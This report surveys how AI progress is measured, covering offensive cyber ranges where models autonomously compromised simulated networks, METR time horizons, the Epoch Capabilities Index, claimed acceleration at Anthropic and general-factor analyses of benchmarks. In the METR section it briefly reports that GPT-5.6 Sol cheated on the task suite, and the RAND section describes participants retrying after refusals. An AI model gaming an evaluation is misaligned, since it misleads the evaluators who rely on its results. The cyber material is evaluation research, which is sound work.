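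The first two horizons differ tenfold, although the AI systems are only a few months apart. One likely reason is that Peters based the times for many of his longest tasks on the first teams to solve them in international competitions, which are much faster than the median participant. He also allowed at most 25 actions per challenge, whereas the agents at Cyber Apocalypse came from teams competing for a good result.

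The rise from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's three hours also comes mostly from a change of method. The newest models in the two studies came out about eight months apart. At a doubling time of five months, that is 1.6 doublings, which would raise six minutes to about 18. Faster progress could explain some of the remaining difference, but so could better time estimates, larger budgets and different tasks.

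The studies disagree on speed as well as on level. Peters's doubling time since 2019 is five months, while Lyptus's estimate for the same period is 9.8 months, almost twice as long. Lyptus's other estimate, 5.7 months, is closer to Peters's but covers a different period. All the studies support the claim that newer systems are better at security challenges, but none gives a figure in hours or months that an evaluator could safely apply to another suite.

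### From single challenges to complete attacks

A system can do well on many single challenges and still be unable to combine the skills they test. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes tests at three levels:

- a single task, such as adapting a piece of code
- a path, in which the system has to complete several steps in sequence
- a campaign, which has several possible routes and in which things can go wrong along the way.

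Irregular starts from real incidents and identifies the decisions the attackers had to make and what each depended on. It then builds a new simulated organisation in which similar decisions arise. The organisation can include outdated systems, security software and simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are. Evaluators record whether the AI system reaches the goal and how it fails, for instance by losing track of earlier findings or persisting with a plan that can't work.

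At first, models did much better on single tasks than on campaigns. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, performed strongly on Atomic Tasks but didn't complete any CyScenarioBench evaluation. An evaluator who had only the single-task scores could have greatly overestimated the model's ability to carry out an attack without help.

AISI tests the same ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a system must complete many steps in order. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly protected company network. AISI records both the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions, so the results also reflect partial progress.

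A long sequence magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a failure at any step ends the attempt. A system that completes each step 95% of the time would finish the range in 19% of attempts. At 98%, it would finish in 52%. Real systems can often retry a step, so single errors matter less, but the calculation shows why completions can become common soon after the first one.

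In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones". A newer version of the model then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a developer can change the result of a test without releasing a new model.

GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as the newer Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence that their abilities differ. If both had a 45% chance of success, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. AISI gave the systems up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and their performance would probably have kept improving with more.

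### Zero Energy

AISI responded with harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger protection than "The Last Ones", and AISI didn't plant a route through it. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover one secret that proved they controlled the research systems.

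Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Expert judgement is an important guide to the difficulty of a new range because there are few earlier results, but this prediction was badly wrong.

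The results separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but don't measure how much their abilities differ, because a record of only failures or only successes gives no finite ability estimate. Even on this one network, 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

Time and cost can still distinguish two systems when their success rates no longer do. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on every attempt they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

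The models also formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This behavior, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges, makes it less likely that the models merely repeated attacks from their training data.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

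AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. This is a reasonable claim about the models, but it doesn't change how hard the network was to attack. The attack might have taken longer or failed if the network had been configured correctly.

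### People with AI and AI without people

All these tests measure what an AI system does alone. AISI also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps people who aren't expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Only half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used three chains of security challenges.

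AI access made little clear difference to whether participants finished a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either.

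For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in a chain. The researchers suggest that AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Refusals may have reduced its effect, since half the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get help.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands itself. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. People in the trial had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The agents' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a program stopped responding.

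The models were about six months newer than the newest ones in the trial, and they ran as agents that could act on their own conclusions. Participants in the trial used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice, try it and report what happened. RAND didn't test the newer models as chatbots or the older ones as agents, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

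The claim that novices can now carry out such attacks is plausible, but it goes slightly beyond the evidence because no novices took part in the follow-up. A novice would have to install the software, choose a target and recognise when something had gone wrong. The researchers expect installation to become easier, partly because chatbots can help with it.

One agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. RAND treats this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems that someone else has already broken into. It also shows why evaluators need to reset the target before each attempt. Otherwise the later agent gets an easier task, and its success may partly reflect the ability of the earlier one.

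### Defenders, stealth and unclear goals

The public benchmark, the private challenges, the time horizons, the ranges and RAND's follow-up all point to rapid improvement, so the claim that AI systems have become much better at security challenges doesn't depend on any one suite. Security scores alone can't show whether the same systems have improved equally in unrelated fields.

The evidence is much weaker for attacks on organisations that actively defend themselves. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to investigate alarms or cut off an intruder, so a model could experiment for 15 hours and make easily detected mistakes. In a real company, one of those mistakes might end the attack. A system that succeeds every time on the range could therefore fail most of the time if it had to remain hidden.

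Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency that helped AISI with the range. He cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. The range also had no defenders, but that limitation is little reassurance to an organisation without an effective security team.

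Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are complex and expensive, and their difficulty depends on the defenders' skill. If a security team does better in March than in January, systems tested in those months haven't faced the same task. Evaluators could make comparisons fairer by using an AI defender and keeping its version fixed, but they would still have to show that getting past this defender predicts success against human teams.

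Real attackers also have to decide what to aim for. Irregular reported in late 2025 that models were good at individual technical steps but poor at keeping track of what they knew about the target and choosing what to try next. In a real spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed, people still chose the targets, checked the AI's work and made the key decisions.

Zero Energy weakens the view that models can't plan a long attack, since the two successful models received an objective and worked out the rest. But the objective was precise, and a program could confirm when they had reached it. A thief inside a real network would have to judge which documents are valuable and when the risk of staying has become too great, and an automatic check for a hidden string can't score those judgements.

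The simulated networks also differ from most real ones. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and kept all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. Real networks can be easier to attack in some ways, because they often contain forgotten accounts and old software.

Offensive tests also leave out what AI does for defenders. The skill that finds a flaw can also help defenders repair it, so a higher attack score doesn't by itself mean that successful attacks will become more common. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests attack, repair and later attacks separately, using flaws that had no public solution.

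Irregular's *FrontierCyber* makes the test much less artificial by setting challenges on real systems. In one challenge, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Early tests have uncovered previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to the companies concerned.

Success on a real system is stronger evidence of practical skill than capturing a flag by exploiting a planted flaw, but it is harder to place on a difficulty scale. Nobody can be sure beforehand how hard an unknown flaw is to find, or whether one exists. Once the manufacturer repairs the flaw, evaluators can give the next AI system the same task only if they have kept the old version.

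## Reading the direction and speed of progress

Evaluators who give graded tests to successive systems can ask whether the newer system is better, how much better it is, and whether progress is speeding up. People often answer all three questions from a single chart, but each answer relies on stronger assumptions about the scale than the one before.

To say that one system is better than another, evaluators need only a scale that ranks systems correctly. To say how much better, they need a meaningful unit, at least over the range between the two systems. To say that progress is speeding up, they need what statisticians call an interval scale, with units of the same size throughout, because they are comparing an early gain near the bottom with a later one near the top. A claim such as "twice as capable" also needs a true zero. The Celsius scale has equal units but no true zero, so 2°C is not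 twice as hot as 1°C.

### How a steady trend can seem to change speed

Suppose the best time horizon doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 32 hours, and the fitted curve keeps a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The table shows the resulting success rates on tasks of three lengths.

| Time horizon | 15-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 23% | 5% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 35% | 8% |
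| 4 hours | 92% | 50% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 95% | 65% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 77% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 99% | 86% | 50% |

On the 4-hour tasks, the successive gains are 12, 15, 15, 12 and 9 percentage points. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although every step is one doubling of the horizon. An evaluator with only 32-hour tasks would see the gains grow from less than 4 points to 15 and might report an acceleration. With only 15-minute tasks, the evaluator would see them shrink from 9 points to less than 2 and might report that AI was reaching a limit. Measured in hours, the horizon grows by 1 hour in the first four months and by 16 hours in the last four.

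All the columns agree that each system is better than the last. They disagree only about the size of the steps.

### The argument that no scale has equal units

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability reliably shows how far apart two systems are. An evaluator first infers from a score what the test measured, such as skill at answering maths questions, and then infers from that what people care about, such as being good at maths. Loose connections at both stages are enough to preserve the order of two systems, but not the distance between them. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better.

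Lewis reviews the main candidates for a better scale. Chess-style ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, have meaningful units. In the underlying formula, a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of beating any given opponent. Evaluators can treat each test question as a game, so that a model scoring 50% (odds of 1 to 1) is twice as strong as one scoring 33% (1 to 2). But this is only strength at answering those questions, and its relation to wider ability is unknown. Even in chess, the best programs never lose to people, which makes them infinitely stronger under the formula, though few would call them infinitely better at the game.

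A different weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index is that its units depend on the S-shaped curve Epoch AI assumes. If the slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well, but he concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the overall picture. Replacing each model's index value with its rank hardly changes the chart, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

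He is more worried about the benchmarks. Their makers design them to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, scores would still climb quickly on each new test, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The formula can detect this only by assuming that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

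Lewis argues that treating each hour of a time horizon as an equal unit of capability has an absurd consequence. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. It would be an ordinary step if each doubling counted as an equal unit instead. Lewis therefore regards the near-straight line of the Epoch index and the steep curve of METR's horizons as the same trend plotted on different scales.

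His argument is convincing against inferring the acceleration of capability itself from one of these charts, but it is much weaker against claims about order.

### What human time can and cannot rescue

The best defense of measuring tasks by human working time is that it has a meaning outside the test. Hours are equal units with a true zero, and an employer understands them without a theory of intelligence. Lee notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take programmers about two seconds and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long. Whether GPT-5's tasks were also 5,400 times as hard is a matter of interpretation, but the length is useful by itself. For example, it can be used to estimate when systems with a horizon of 12 hours will manage a 40-hour task. The increase requires about 1.7 doublings, which would take about seven months if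 the horizon doubles every four months and about a year if it doubles every seven.

Hours of work can also measure the gain from one model to the next directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison doesn't depend on a difficulty scale or an assumed curve, because everyone did the same task. However, it covers only one task, and it measures how much a model adds to human work rather than what the model can do alone.

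The reply therefore means we can still ask how much longer the tasks have become and whether their length is doubling faster, but it doesn't make hours a unit of ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a system could go from completing 2-minute tasks to completing 30-minute tasks with only a small improvement in ability.

### METR's measured horizons

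Lee gives approximate horizons for several leading models. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures and the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

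Progress appears to accelerate, with the doubling time halving over the series, but the last step depends on METR's very uncertain figure for Opus 4.6. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about 8 months at the lower end of that figure's confidence interval (5 hours) and less than six weeks at the upper end (66 hours).

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours. That range spans 1.3 doublings, or five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, pointed out that Opus 4.6 is roughly on the existing trend line for 80% success but well above the line for 50%. Much of the jump may be due to noise.

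Trends fitted to many models are steadier. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at three to four months, depending on the starting year, close to METR's own estimate of 89 days. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year. The analysis predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly expand reinforcement learning.

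ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

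The trend still holds because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor cancels out. If true horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours appear as 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4, each is still double the one before. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and tasks labelled 32 hours would have taken 64 hours for the people who timed the 2-hour tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from 2 to 32 hours in 16 months would then be a rise from 2 to 64 hours, which is five doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

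METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, to the data because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where growth will end. Exponential growth so far is therefore compatible with a later plateau at almost any height.

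By May 2026 the suite could no longer measure the strongest systems precisely. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 11.3 hours in June was slightly lower than Opus 4.6's four months earlier, but METR didn't consider the June result robust because the model cheated. Neither the apparent jump in February nor the apparent standstill in June is good evidence of a change in speed.

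METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR concluded that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Exponential growth alone doesn't show whether the pace has changed, since a horizon that doubles every seven months also grows exponentially.

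Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend doesn't carry over to real work. He calculates that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This seriously challenges forecasts based on METR's trend, but the tasks were not a fixed suite. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the later tasks were harder, success rates would understate the progress.

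### Saturation, and how to link old and new suites

Tests normally run into the difficulty that METR has with its strongest systems. Lee traces this in MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences within that range could be due to chance. A chart of these scores would show rapid progress and then a halt, even though the models kept improving after the test could no longer measure it.

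Ho and colleagues add that a benchmark can't distinguish between very weak models either, since they all score 0%. Systems improve so quickly that they spend little time between 0% and the top score, so no single benchmark can show whether progress over many years has sped up.

Adding harder tasks makes it possible to tell systems apart again, but it is expensive. METR pays its human participants at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to do such a task, since some would have to leave their jobs for weeks.

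The new suite also needs a link to the old one. Otherwise a chart that combines old systems' results on the old suite with new systems' results on the new one could show a jump that comes from the change of tasks. Evaluators can make the link in two ways:

- **Shared systems:** they run some of the same systems on both suites and compare the results.
- **Shared tasks:** they keep some of the old tasks in the new suite, so that the difficulty of the new tasks is measured against familiar ones.

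Suppose three systems have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours on the old suite and 1.25, 2.5 and 5 hours on the new one. The new figures are all 25% higher, so the evaluator can divide them by 1.25 to continue the old series. If the ratio of new to old differed widely between systems, no single correction would work, and the suites would probably be measuring different mixtures of skills.

When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it linked the new version to the old one by keeping many tasks and retesting some models. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. It left out the other models because they were no longer available, were far behind the leading models at release, or, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the test software.

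Losing old models weakens a long series of measurements. Evaluators can learn almost nothing about how an old suite relates to a new one from a system that passes everything on the old suite or fails everything on the new one, so they have to connect the oldest systems to the newest through a chain of intermediate ones. If each link typically introduces an error of 20%, and the errors are independent, three links together typically introduce an error of about 37%.

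METR grades both its old and new task suites by how long the tasks take humans, a safeguard that most benchmarks lack. A 40-hour task therefore extends the scale of a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours, even if no system has attempted both. This works only if the people who timed the new tasks were about as skilled and well informed as those who timed the old ones.

### The trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index

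The Epoch Capabilities Index relies entirely on links of this kind because it combines benchmarks that mostly tested different models. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026 (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These points have meaning only within the index. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but this is weak evidence of acceleration because the two trends start at different dates and the two versions may use different benchmarks and models.

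The case for an earlier acceleration is stronger. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, about when METR's horizons also began to grow faster, and treats the similar timing as a check on METR's result. Lewis replies that both changes could come from the same flaw in measurement.

Epoch AI found that the three measures on which it detected acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and companies can use reinforcement learning most effectively. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. Faster progress since 2024 is therefore well supported in programming and mathematics, but not in other areas.

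### Has AI sped up progress at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) claims that progress has accelerated. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' results, data on computing power and interviews with researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

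METR's overall judgement is similar but less precise. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain of this figure. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

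Lewis's argument applies here because the claim compares gains on different parts of the scale. For the whole 1.9-fold speed-up to be an illusion, a point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only about half as much ability as a point gained earlier, or two thirds as much at the lower end of the interval. That much distortion is possible in an index whose newest benchmarks few models have attempted, but slight unevenness could not explain the whole speed-up.

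The choice of comparison period may matter more. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the company's index had risen 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If 13 points a year would have been normal for the earlier period, the speed-up is only about 1.5 times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly notes that Anthropic had lagged behind on the Epoch index, so a sudden rise with Mythos Preview could mean that it had caught up with its rivals. He adds that a single model has little effect on the best estimate of a trend, and that an unusually large increase in training compute could bring forward gains that the company can't keep repeating.

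The result also depends on which models the analysis includes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could instead suggest that Mythos was a single large step and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that the company has not released and outsiders can't test.

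METR lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. But if AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

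Outsiders can check little of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers progress faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

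## Checking whether one kind of task predicts the others

The best evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from programming and mathematics, and a security suite measures only one kind of task. An evaluator who uses such results to support claim 3, that a system is better across many kinds of task, has to assume that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have studied this assumption in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to AI models.

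### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, or *g*. Statisticians call this a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

A general factor describes how scores on different tasks rise and fall together across a group of models. It can be strong in a group of weak models, if the better ones are better at everything, and absent in a group of models that each excel at a different kind of task. Finding one therefore doesn't show that any of the models is generally intelligent, in either the breadth or the efficiency sense.

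Researchers extract the factor from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test:

1. They rescale each column to have the same average and the same spread, so that a test marked out of 10 counts as much as one marked out of 100.
2. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between the two scores, and 1 means that each predicts the other perfectly.
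3. They find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, known as the first principal component.
4. They calculate what share of the total variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) this component accounts for, and compare it with the share found in random data of the same shape.

If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, which is not negative, the share is:

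share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five tests, the first principal component accounts for 20% of the variance if the tests are unrelated, 60% if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and 92% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variance that the tests share from the variance specific to each test, which includes measurement error. Its percentages are only roughly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

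Scores can show a strong general factor even if no single ability causes them. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests correlate if each draws on many small skills and they share some of those skills. If two tests each depend equally on 100 unrelated skills and share 50 of them, their correlation is 0.5. A security challenge and a programming test could correlate just because both require reading code and running commands.

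### Results for language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those for people, whose scores on mental tests typically have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

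The difference is partly due to the tests. Many of them had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full intelligence test for people, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one, but that model didn't fit. They found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or merely what the models had learned.

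Newer studies have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models, but this analysis used only five benchmarks, two of which test mathematics.

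The first component captured less of the variance, about half, in a more varied collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes these benchmarks, which were created since 2023 and include games, video questions and office work on a computer. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap with an estimate based on similar models, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are.

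A second, much weaker component separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI considers it only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming agents.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the early analysis *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models available for testing and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which models and benchmarks are analysed, so an evaluator can't assume that a factor found in one set of tests extends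 to kinds of task the set left out.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also claims to find specialised abilities beneath the general one. After its author removed the first component from the five benchmarks' scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a general component itself produces negative correlations, because a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, the expected average is −1/4, almost exactly the reported figure. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed linked to hard science questions, and school mathematics to programming, though 19 models are too few to establish such groups.

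The most practical evidence for a general factor is that it helps to predict scores. Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on unseen tasks better when they assumed one general ability and several narrower ones than when they assumed a single ability. However, the tasks were new only to the model being tested. Other models had already attempted them, so the researchers knew how hard each question was and which abilities it required. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on a new kind of work doesn't have that information.

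### Size and training as a shared cause

The main objection to reading these correlations as evidence of one general ability is that models differ greatly in size and amount of training. A larger model with more training tends to do better on every test. Security and history scores could therefore rise together even if the two skills were unrelated, just as a richer school might have both a better orchestra and a better football team.

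Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a shared part, set by its size and training, and a separate part that affects only that test. If the parts are unrelated and each test has the same variances, then:

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + separate variance)

In a group that includes both small, old models and large, new ones, the shared variance might be 9 and the separate variance 1, so the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models of similar size and training, the shared variance might be only 1. The correlation is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the tests and the separate skills are the same.

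The typical error in predicting a history score from a security score is about the same in both groups, at 1.4 points in the varied group and 1.2 in the similar one. But the typical spread of history scores is 3.2 points in the varied group and only 1.4 in the similar one, so among similar models the error is nearly as large as the differences the evaluator wants to predict. An evaluator could therefore use security scores to tell that this year's models are better at history than those of three years ago, but not to tell reliably which of two leading models is better at it.

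The data support part of this objection. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmark scores. After adjustment for release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. So the tendency of newer models to be better at everything explains some of the general factor, but not most of it. However, adjusting for date doesn't remove differences in size, since developers often release large and small models at the same time.

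Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If the relationship were a straight line, parameter count would account for only 29% of the variance in general scores (0.54 squared). This probably understates the influence of scale, because parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of training data, and because extra parameters helped small models most.

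*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026) proposes a way to separate model size from capability. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for size, and its dominant factor often mostly reflects size. Methods that predict scores from model size ignore measurement error and overfit the benchmarks used to build them. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on other benchmarks more accurately than the size-based method. Developers often keep the size of commercial models secret, so evaluators can't easily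 apply the method to the strongest systems.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks dropped from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The author suggests that models had begun to specialise. The drop could also have occurred because the models had become more alike in scale. If that alone lowered the correlation between four tests from 0.9 to 0.5, the same arithmetic shows that the share would fall from 92.5% to 62.5%. The later group also contained four models, which the author accepts is too few to confirm a change.

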